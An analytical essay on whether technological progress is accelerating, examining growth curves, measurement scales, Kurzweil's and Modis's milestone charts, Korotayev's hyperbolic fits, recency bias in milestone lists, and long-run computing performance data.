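# Is Technological Progress Accelerating? The Evidence Apart from Singularity Forecasts

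## What the claim of acceleration says, and what has been added to it

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology has long been improving at an increasing rate. People have found support for it in records of the power of steam engines, the price of computing and the size of the world economy, among others. The best-known version comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who holds that the acceleration follows a law and has a known cause. He also expects it to lead, in the 2040s, to a technological singularity, a period in which technology changes human life beyond recognition or prediction.

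A much more modest version of the claim is that technology has improved at a rising rate. It leaves open why the rate rose, how long it will keep rising and where it leads. Whether the evidence supports it depends first on what "a rising rate" means, and people use the phrase in two ways.

### Two kinds of acceleration

A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 7% a year gains 7 in the first year. After ten years it stands at 197 and gains about 14 in the next year; after thirty years it stands at 761 and gains 53. This is absolute acceleration, because each year's gain is larger than the last. Proportional acceleration would mean that the percentage growth rate itself rises and doubling times shrink, but here the rate stays at 7% and the quantity always takes a little over ten years to double, whether from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

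Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant and superexponential when that rate rises. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme superexponential case, because its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, all three start at 100 and first double after ten years.

| Level | Exponential (doublings take 10, 10, 10, 10 … years) | Superexponential (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … years) | Hyperbolic (10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … years) |
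|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 400 | year 20 | year 15 | year 15 |
| 800 | year 30 | year 18.3 | year 17.5 |
| 1,600 | year 40 | year 20.8 | year 18.75 |
| 102,400 | year 100 | year 29.3 | year 19.98 |
| Infinity | never | never | year 20 |

In the superexponential column, the doubling times are ten years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. They keep shrinking, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. In the hyperbolic column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … comes to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Year 20 is the mathematical singularity, which is a property of the formula and not an event. Although only the hyperbolic column has a singularity, the two columns reach 800 less than a year apart, so they are hard to tell apart in a short or noisy series.

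*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an online discussion, covers the exponential and hyperbolic cases with one equation, g = s·y^B, where y is the size of the thing growing, g is its percentage growth rate and s is a constant. If B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential. If B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in the hyperbolic column, where it is 5% at a level of 100, 10% at 200 and 20% at 400. For any B above zero, y reaches infinity in a finite time, which is 1/(B·g₀) years if growth starts at rate g₀. With a starting rate of 5%, that is 20 years for B = 1 and 200 years for B = 0.1.

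Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, warns readers not to confuse exponential growth with accelerating growth. A virus that doubles its cases every week grows exponentially, while an economy that doubles faster as it gets bigger grows superexponentially. On a chart that spaces $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion evenly, exponential growth is a straight line and superexponential growth curves upwards. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* instead checks how much is added each year. Under exponential growth, a quantity that has doubled in size adds twice as much per year as before, so adding more than twice as much suggests superexponential growth.

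Much of the disagreement about acceleration comes from mixing the two senses. In a blog discussion of Kurzweil on Econlib (2005), one reader pointed out that 1%, 3% and 10% growth are all exponential. In another online thread, *Is technological change accelerating?*, one participant took the "choppy but clear exponential curve" in most technical measures as proof of acceleration. A second thought that change was not accelerating by most reasonable standards, since nothing recent matched the years from 1890 to 1905. A third thought that acceleration over long periods was indisputable and that the real dispute was whether it was exponential. They hardly contradicted each other, because the first meant absolute acceleration in measured performance, the second was comparing landmark inventions from different periods, and the third was asking about the shape of the curve.

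In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted about twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of 2001. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate of progress means the yearly gain, that is steady growth of about 7% a year. A century of such gains adds up to a little over 14,000 times the first year's gain, and counting each decade at the pace reached by its end gives roughly twenty thousand. The figure therefore doesn't require proportional acceleration. Kurzweil also claims proportional acceleration, which he calls "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. That separate and much stronger claim needs its own evidence.

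### The choice of scale

Suppose a machine takes 20 minutes to do a job, and each year's new model takes one minute less. Progress is linear when measured in minutes per job. Measured in jobs per hour, it accelerates from 3 to 6 by year 10, 12 by year 15 and 60 by year 19, and reaches infinity in year 20, as in the hyperbolic column. The acceleration comes from the nonlinear conversion between the two measures, and converting back removes it. Taking logarithms likewise turns exponential growth into a straight line, so 100, 200, 400 and 800 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

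Minutes and jobs per hour are real quantities, and a buyer can say which of them matters, but many scores are not quantities of this kind. A ranking gives only an order. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so we can compare this year's gain with last year's. Percentages also need a true zero, which kilograms and dollars have. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which sets out formal conditions for runaway self-improvement, relies on the fact that multiplying a measure by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, preserves qualitative statements about growth and about reaching infinity. Adding a constant does, however, change percentage growth rates. If we add 100 to every value of the 7% series above, its growth starts at 3.5% and climbs towards 7%, a proportional acceleration that comes entirely from moving the zero.

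The difficulty is worst with scores for AI systems. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two popular charts. One shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale and rises roughly in a straight line. The other shows time horizons, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, and these rise exponentially. The essay argues that the charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, and that neither measures capability itself. Modelling assumptions set the size of the index's steps, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as going from 85 to 100. *General capability* concludes that if scores only rank models, they cannot show whether capabilities are accelerating.

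*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is more lenient. Test designers choose the tasks and may cluster them around one level of difficulty, so ten points gained early and ten gained late can represent quite different amounts of progress. Measures in natural units, such as time horizons or the hours an AI tool saves its users, largely avoid this problem. That seems right, but the machine with the shrinking minutes had natural units on both axes. Natural units make a claim about task lengths meaningful, but they don't make it a claim about ability in general.

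The point of comparison can matter as much as the axis. Researchers often express progress in AI algorithms as a multiplier, meaning how many times more computation an older algorithm would need for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) considers a series of increasingly large models that all share one improvement over the standard transformer, the design behind today's language models. Measured against the standard transformer, the multiplier is constant, showing no progress. Measured against a different reference algorithm, its growth can look exponential or fall somewhere in between. Researchers can therefore keep measuring large gains over a fixed starting point even when current models are not improving.

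Technology as a whole has no agreed unit of measurement. On Econlib, the commenter Barkley Rosser observed that patent counts had accelerated for decades, while productivity growth had changed little from decade to decade. One participant in *Is technological change accelerating?* proposed measuring the share of economic activity that rests on new technology, but then had trouble classifying a genetically modified tomato. Agriculture is more than 5,000 years old and tomatoes have been in much of the world for about 500, but the barcode label and the airfreight are recent. Anyone who defends the general claim of acceleration therefore has to name a measure and explain why equal increases in it should count as equal progress.

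### Five claims that usually travel together

Writers on acceleration tend to run together five claims:

- an observed trend: by some stated measure, technology has improved at a rising rate up to now;
- a mechanism, or proposed cause, such as better tools speeding up the making of better tools;
- a dated forecast, on which the rise continues and brings a particular event by a particular year;
- a theory of mind, usually that thinking is computation and that engineers can copy the brain's design;
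- a theory of evolution, on which technology carries on the work of biological evolution and obeys the same law.

The general claim is only that technological progress is accelerating, and it could be true even if all the other claims were false. Tom Davidson distinguishes the trend from its mechanism in Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, on the grounds that one can distrust every detailed model of why growth rose over the long run and still know that it rose. The other claims vary in how much they depend on the trend. An explanation of acceleration can be right only if acceleration happened, whereas the theory of mind could be true either way.

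Kurzweil combines all five. He reports a trend in which computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The mechanism he proposes is positive feedback, in which each stage of progress supplies the methods for the next and success attracts more money. In 2001 he predicted that a thousand dollars' worth of computing would match one human brain in about 2023 and the whole human race in about 2049. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the two dates most often linked with his name: 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the Singularity.

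Kurzweil bases his estimate of the brain's computing power on a theory of mind. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He concedes that human-level intelligence requires software as well as this hardware, and he expects the software to come from scanning the brain in enough detail to copy its design. He also relies on a theory of evolution, in which technology continues biological evolution and any evolutionary process grows exponentially. This is why he expects computing to keep improving after the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In his account, any one method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off, and a new method takes over as the old one flattens.

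In Kurzweil's mathematical model of the mechanism, the power of computers, V, is proportional to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build them, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, dW/dt = cW, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. In these equations, using better tools to make better tools does not raise the percentage growth rate. To make it rise, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that N grows exponentially. Then dW/dt = cNW, and the percentage growth rate, cN, rises in proportion to spending. The shrinking doubling times therefore depend as much on the assumed growth in spending as on the assumption about technology.

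Different mechanisms can fit the same historical trend but may lead to very different forecasts. One participant in *Is technological change accelerating?* suggested that population is the main driver, because more people means more inventors and finer specialisation. Up to the present, this would look much like Kurzweil's feedback, but progress should stagnate once births fall in the most populous regions.

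The word "singularity" also suggests a mathematical feature that the law lacks. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and neither exponential nor double exponential growth has one. Kurzweil himself says that growth rates will stay finite and that the change will only look like a rupture to people with present-day minds.

### From Henry Adams to the three schools

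The American historian Henry Adams made most of this argument well before computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he used coal to measure progress and found that the power the world drew from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against ocean steamers by taking the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship and halving it for each earlier decade. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

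A quantity that doubles every ten years grows at a constant 7% a year, as in the first example, so its proportional growth isn't accelerating. Adams got the acceleration from the centuries before 1800, for which he had no comparable figures. For that period, he wrote, "theory may assume what it likes", and he tried doubling times of twenty-five or fifty years. For the growth of thought he used a "formula of squares", adding that any other formula would do as well. He had measured exponential growth over sixty years and assumed that doubling times were longer further back. In a later essay he predicted that the curve would run straight up to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

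The mathematician John von Neumann usually comes next in such histories because of a sentence written by his friend Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later authors, including Kurzweil, presented Ulam's wording as a quotation from von Neumann. The sentence gives no mechanism or date and does not mention intelligent machines, so of all the early statements it is the closest to describing only a trend, though with a sense of foreboding.

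Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made intelligent machines central to the claim of acceleration. His first attempt at the subject in print, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was an article in *Omni* in January 1983. In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry), and the world would pass beyond human understanding. He was surer of this outcome than of the process leading to it, which he thought could not yet be predicted and did not matter.

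Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned this into an argument in *Technological Singularity*. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident that the event would happen, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Several routes do make an outcome more likely if they can fail separately. But Vinge said that three of the four depended on better computer hardware, and he described how they might all fail together if hardware performance levelled off because nobody could automate the design work. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical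 riches.

Kurzweil then based his argument on the process of acceleration itself, claiming that it followed a law that could be used to predict the date of the Singularity. Vinge's argument had not depended on knowing how the Singularity would arrive.

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so future developments can be dated fairly precisely. Vinge's school, Event Horizon, holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything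 after such minds appear. The Intelligence Explosion school, which Yudkowsky shared with the statistician I. J. Good, holds that smarter minds can design still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that this becomes a runaway process that continues until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three together. Their core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's Moore's law through the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts the Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than the old curve. Even the core claim of Accelerating Change goes beyond the general claim of acceleration, because it includes a cause. Without the cause, only his comparison remains, that change is faster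 today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago.

### Fisher and Severini on the roots of the dispute

Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the long-running dispute over whether advanced AI will transform society comes less from technical disagreement than from differing assumptions about history and technological change. They divide the participants into transformationalists and skeptics, each with a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil regard the transformation as inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom regard it as probable. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but reject the transformationalists' curve. The physicist Theodore Modis, for instance, fits S-curves instead of Kurzweil's exponentials. Strong skeptics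 doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

Fisher and Severini argue that three questions separate the camps: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, what time span is suitable for predictions, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. They describe three possible worlds for the last question: a stagnation world, where bottlenecks grow faster than innovations; a steady-state world, where the two keep pace; and a singularity world, where innovations outpace bottlenecks and each makes the next one easier. They think science cannot prove the answer to any of the three questions, and that transformationalists bear the heavier burden because their position requires a favourable answer to every one.

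The skeptics also make an assumption about history when they treat S-curves as the natural shape of growth. Fisher and Severini object that this presupposes what it should explain. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he offered the forecast as notional. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States stood at about 92% and was still rising.

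Fisher and Severini are less convincing on how far Kurzweil's assumptions have spread. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that those experts had already absorbed the same ideas, noting that 31% of those surveyed responded and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. These figures are good reason to suspect a skewed sample, but they do not establish what the respondents believed or why.

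Their question about innovation and its obstacles also blurs the distinction between absolute and proportional acceleration. They contrast exponential growth with steady-state growth, but if new ideas add a constant percentage to technology each year, steady-state growth is also exponential, and its yearly gains already increase without end. Their singularity world, where every innovation lowers the cost of the next, seems to require shrinking doubling times. They may well be right that no one can prove how doubling times will change in the future, but past doubling times can be checked wherever someone has kept a usable measure.

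## Kurzweil's chart of milestones from early life to the computer

Kurzweil wanted to show that progress had accelerated for billions of years, but records such as Adams's coal figures cover only decades. He therefore used a milestone list, which gives dates for events that someone has judged to be major steps in natural or human history. He argued that if the intervals between these events keep shrinking, the process behind them is speeding up.

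Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity* starts with early life and ends with the computer. Each event is a dot. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the stretch from 10 to 100 years ago is as wide as the stretch from 1 billion to 10 billion. The dots lie close to a straight line that descends towards the present.

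Kurzweil took the dates from about thirty publications, most of them on fossils and early humans, and chose the events himself. To show that the line did not depend on his choice, he drew other versions using other people's lists. The best documented version uses 27 milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption. Some of these milestones appear below, each with the gap to the next.

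| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion, plants on land | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel, writing, first large civilisations | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Modern physics, radio, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

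The last column shows why the line is straight. The gap between each event and the next is about half the event's age, whether the event is hundreds of millions of years old or a hundred years old. Of the 26 gaps in the list, all but the last are between a third and three quarters of the event's age.

### How Modis made his list

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then collected thirteen lists with 302 dates between them, as he describes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, for which Modis supplied the dates. The thirteenth list was his own. He added it partly because only Sagan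 had covered the twentieth century, and Sagan's calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, was too coarse for recent events. The most recent part of the line therefore depends heavily on Modis's own selection.

To merge the lists, Modis sorted the 302 dates into time buckets that grow logarithmically wider towards the past. He sized the buckets so that each contained one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. He reports that the clusters were already visible when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. Even so, the procedure builds in part of the chart's pattern, because taking one milestone from each bucket, when the buckets widen by a constant factor, spaces the milestones roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale whatever the dates are.

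Modis also needed the milestones to be comparable, so he assumed that they were all equally important. He defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so the added complexity is one divided by that time. The latest version of the list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, by Modis (2026), has 14 entries, from the domestication of fire to AI. The entry for *Homo sapiens* and spoken language came about 200,000 years before the next one, while the entry for the internet and genome sequencing came 28 years before the next. By Modis's formula, which doesn't take into account what either event changed, the internet and genome sequencing added about 7,000 times as much complexity as our species and its language.

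Under the formula, later events can also change the scores of earlier ones. Modis had expected the next milestone around 2033. When he decided that it had come in 2023, with AI, the shorter gap raised the internet's complexity score. AI has no score yet, because that depends on when the following milestone occurs.

### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's reply

The journalist Kevin Drum broadly agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, but in 2005 he complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the milestone chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been about a week apart. If each gap is about half the age of the event, an invention made a month ago should have had a successor two weeks later, and an invention made two weeks ago should have had one after a week.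 Drum asked why the Singularity was forty years away rather than imminent.

Kurzweil replied by email that it is not valid to extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. He wrote that a trend can be continued only if the time axis is linear and one has checked that the technology will not reach a limit. He said the chart's purpose was "simply to show that a phenomenon has in fact accelerated in the past". When the writer Kevin Kelly took up Drum's point a year later, Kurzweil (2006) repeated in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the chart was meant only to show past acceleration, and called the extension "utterly invalid".

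He is right that the line can't be extended into the future. An axis that counts years before the present can't show future dates, and a logarithmic one can't show the present either, because it never reaches zero. But Drum extended the line from about 1975 to 2005, a period that was already over and that the axis does cover. If the line describes how progress accelerated in the past, it should also describe those thirty years, and it fits them badly.

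The reply also separates the general claim of acceleration from the forecast of a date. On Kurzweil's own account, the milestone chart does not support 2045 or any other year, despite its title and the billions of years it covers. His dates have to come from other trends, such as the falling price of computing. Someone could therefore reject the date and still accept everything the chart was meant to establish.

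### Korotayev's curve

Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, showed that the milestones follow a different curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took Modis's 27 milestones and replaced each gap by its inverse, which gives a rate in milestones per year. A gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02. He then searched for the formula that fitted these rates best and found

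rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. R², the share of the variation for which a formula accounts, was 0.999.

In 1829, 200 years before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone per century. In the year 29, it gives about one per millennium, and 200,000 years ago, about one per hundred thousand years. The rate rises tenfold each time the distance to 2029 shrinks tenfold. The formula is therefore hyperbolic, with a mathematical singularity in 2029, where it divides by zero.

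In Korotayev's formula, the rate of milestones doubles between 1829 and 1929, again by 1979 and again by 2004, whereas exponential growth would double it at fixed intervals. The formula gives one milestone every 14 years for the year 2000. If the rate had doubled every decade until then, as Kurzweil assumes, it would have been about a thousand times lower in 1900, or one milestone every 14,000 years, which no list of inventions supports.

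Part of the disagreement is over whether to plot the trend by milestone number or by year. Modis also fitted an exponential, but he used milestone number. In his fit, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so the next gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Plotted by year, the same trend is hyperbolic, because all the future gaps add up to only about 25 years.

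The R² of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because the gaps in the list range from 6 billion years to 45 years, and over so wide a range even large errors barely lower R². If every gap were off the curve by a factor of two, R² would still be about 0.985.

The data also barely constrain the date of the singularity. For an event thousands of years old, counting to 2000 or to 2029 makes no difference, so only the last few milestones can help decide between the two dates. If we keep the same simple form of the equation but put the singularity in 2000, when Modis drew up his list and the year from which he counted his ages, R² falls only from 0.9989 to 0.9986.

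Korotayev does not expect progress to become infinite or even extremely fast. He sees 2029 as a sign that the old pattern has to end around then and give way to a long slowdown, which he thinks began some decades earlier. His main reason is an analogy with world population, which followed a curve of the same form until the early 1970s, more than fifty years before that curve reaches infinity.

Modis also expects a slowdown. In 2002 he preferred an S-curve, with 70% confidence, to the exponential, with 30%, and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. He thought the exponential absurd because it would have put all future change before 2026. Two decades later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential fit had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared. Korotayev's formula does no better if we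 take it literally. Starting from the internet in 1995, it puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, while Modis's latest list has only AI, in 2023.

That is good evidence that the hyperbola has not continued to the present, but weaker evidence that change has begun to slow. The last four gaps in the 2026 list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and the last is the shortest of all. Modis's peak comes from the fitted curve, which places the next milestone around 2050, not from any gap that has already lengthened.

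### A timeline that always ends today

All these fits assume that the milestones reflect the pace of history. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that they reflect how people make lists. On an ordinary timeline covering a very long period, recent events would be crammed into the last millimetre, so the obvious solution is a logarithmic timeline that ends today. If whoever compiles the list then spreads events evenly along that timeline, Kurzweil's line appears whatever actually happened.

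Suppose a compiler picks four events, from 1,000, 100, 10 and one years ago, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and nine years, so the gap after each of the first three events is 90% of that event's age. On Kurzweil's axes, the points (1,000, 900), (100, 90) and (10, 9) lie on a straight line.

If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the logarithms of successive ages differ by a constant, so the ages themselves have a constant ratio, q. An event of age A is then followed by one of age A/q. The gap between them is A − A/q, or A(1 − 1/q), which is always the same share of A. With q = 10 that share is 90%, and with q = 2 it is 50%, close to the typical share in Modis's list.

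A compiler can therefore produce the chart just by choosing events each about half as old as the one before, without intending to deceive anyone or deliberately spacing the events logarithmically. According to the post, someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as we would for the twentieth, while a compiler today would probably reduce them all to "the Reformation". Modis's list also groups older events together. One entry in the 2026 version covers Buddha, democracy and city states, whereas the internet and AI get an entry each.

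Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, came to the same suspicion from his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He had found that major events since the first modern humans left Africa fit a series of halving intervals that converge on about 2040. He warned readers that he was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see that date. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who notes that printing came to Europe around 1444, that Columbus reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation began 24 years after that. The historian would have predicted that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that people and societies looking back may give the same amount of memory to each period, even though each is twice as long as the one after it.

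If so, the date of the singularity should depend on when the chart is drawn. Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the same graph drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800. Modis's milestones fit this claim fairly well. If we cut his list off in 1800 and count ages from then, the gaps after the wheel and writing, classical thought, the invention of zero, and the Renaissance are 52%, 45%, 73% and 93% of the events' ages. The last two are somewhat high, but the difference would be hardly noticeable on a chart that spans eight or more powers of ten.

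In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeats a passage he published in 2012 over an editor's objections, which concedes that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He replies that a handful of events of the highest importance should not be forgotten even over 700,000 years, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything of that rank.

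The second reply defends the forecasts more than the acceleration, most of which took place before the Renaissance. It also doesn't settle how to count events that everyone remembers. A compiler still has to decide whether the Reformation and the voyages of discovery are separate milestones or parts of one. We cannot check the first reply, because we have no list of the most important Stone Age events to compare with what has survived.

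### Can independent lists share a bias?

The best argument for taking the chart seriously comes from a second list. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled 20 turning points in the history of life and civilisation without knowing of Modis's work. As Korotayev established, the two men did not use a single source in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works and most of the others were translations into Russian. Korotayev had doubted both lists, and had many complaints about their selection and dating of events. He changed his mind when he fitted the same kind of formula to each:

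| | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 20 |
| Constant in the numerator | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent of the time remaining | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Date of the mathematical singularity | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev takes such close agreement between independent lists as a sign that the regularity is real. Independence rules out copying and makes it unlikely that one person's tastes produced the curve, but the two men could still share a bias. Both lived around the year 2000, wanted to cover billions of years in a few dozen entries, and included the technology of their own time. Twenty events spread evenly over 4 billion years would be 200 million years apart, which would leave no room for human history, so anyone making such a list has to crowd the events towards the present.

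Each row of the table then has an ordinary explanation. Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline gives an exponent of 1. A timeline that ends around 2000 gives a date not far from 2000, and the constant depends on how finely the compiler divides the past. The match is also looser than it looks in the table, since successive gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.1 in Modis's exponential fit and by 2.67 in Panov's calculation. Korotayev warns against making much of the nearly identical dates, which he thinks are largely due to coincidence. Panov got 2004 when he applied a different method to his own list.

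The lists also share only one milestone with essentially the same name and date, the origin of life. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and Korotayev himself calls the correlation between them "really weak". If Modis and Panov had timed the same accelerating process, we would expect their curves to match because they had recorded many of the same events. Their curves match even though they recorded different events, as we would expect if the curve comes from how they spaced their entries.

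Modis has since revised the list of milestones that Kurzweil used, changing some of the dates and their order. In the earlier list, *Homo sapiens* emerges 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 325,000 years ago. In the 2026 list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows 300,000 years ago. The new list still gives a smooth curve, with an R² of 0.98. For the 2025 revision, Modis emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates and added 25 milestones supplied by ChatGPT, but he again sorted the dates into buckets that widen geometrically towards the past.

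Psychologists have direct evidence that people who have never met favour the recent past in the same way. For *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009), Liu, Paez and colleagues asked roughly 1,600 students in 12 countries which seven events they would teach as the most important in world history. On average, 72% of the events came from the past hundred years. The preference for recent events appeared in China and India, despite their long histories, and in East Timor, where war had badly disrupted schooling. In at least six countries, students also named George W. Bush, who was then in office, among the most important people of the last thousand years.

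If the students had spread their events evenly on a logarithmic timeline from 5,000 years ago to last year, about 54% would have fallen in the last century. Their preference for recent events was more than strong enough to produce a curve like Kurzweil's. Liu and colleagues did not ask about technology, and most of the answers concerned war and politics. Scientists who consult reference works may be less biased than students answering from memory, and the twentieth century may really have had an unusually large number of important events. But the survey shows that a dozen groups in different countries can all favor the recent past for reasons that have little to do with shared sources.

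Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline is not always a sign of bias. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes a deceleration over the first few billion years after the Big Bang, with events crowded at the start and then thinning out. Those events cluster around the Big Bang, whose date is the same whoever draws up the list, whereas the milestones on Kurzweil's chart cluster around the compiler's own lifetime.

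We can test the chart by comparing lists made in different periods. If progress is accelerating towards a fixed date, all the lists should point to that date, but if compilers favour their own time, later lists should point to later dates. For example, Modis placed the peak of change around 1990 in his 2002 fit, and between the internet of 1995 and the AI of 2023 in his 2025 fit. Two lists by one author cannot settle the matter. A proper test would need lists that people drew up in, say, 1700 and 1850, without hindsight.

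Without such a test, the chart is very weak evidence for the general claim of acceleration. It is not evidence against it either, because a compiler who spaces events logarithmically will get the same line whether progress sped up, slowed down or kept a constant pace, as long as every period contains something worth listing. That condition fails only at the recent end. Nobody could fill the last month of Drum's extension with inventions as important as the telephone, so the line has to break off, and it does so within living memory.

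There are good reasons to believe that people invented more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. These reasons come from comparing equal stretches of time and from the tools people left behind, and they don't depend on the chart or its disputed biological entries. To find out how quickly the pace rose, we need quantities that we can measure the same way at every date, without first deciding which events were important.

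## Performance records for computers and other technologies

Some measures of technical performance have kept the same meaning for more than a century. Bits measure the storage capacity of both punched cards and optical disks, and operations per second measure the speed of both mechanical calculators and supercomputers. Koh and Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a database of such measurements in 2006. They assumed that each kind of performance had improved at a constant percentage rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) used the same data to test that assumption.

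The data cover the storage, transmission and processing of information. Nagy and colleagues measured the performance of each, both on its own and per dollar, which gave them six series. For processing, the two series are millions of instructions per second and the same figure per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage technologies range from punched cards to optical disks, and the processing technologies from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

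They kept only the records in each series, meaning values better than every earlier one. An incomplete database is therefore usable as long as it contains the best machines of each period. But this method can't show a stall at the end of a series, because a stall appears only as a long gap between one record and the next.

### A test for shrinking doubling times

Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale, treating each measurement's distance from the line as independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues found that the points did not follow straight lines, and that measurements close together in time tended to stray in the same direction. Treating such points as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so they allowed for the correlation. They also let the trend bend:

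y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the year, α and β set the level and speed of improvement, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches 0, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. The percentage growth rate is β·y^(−λ), so it rises with performance if λ is negative and falls if λ is positive. This is the equation g = s·y^B from the first section, with −λ in place of B.

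When λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, about 0.69 times the absolute value of λ. If λ is −0.1, for example, the doubling time falls by about seven years per century, say from ten years to three. It eventually reaches zero, at the date of the mathematical singularity.

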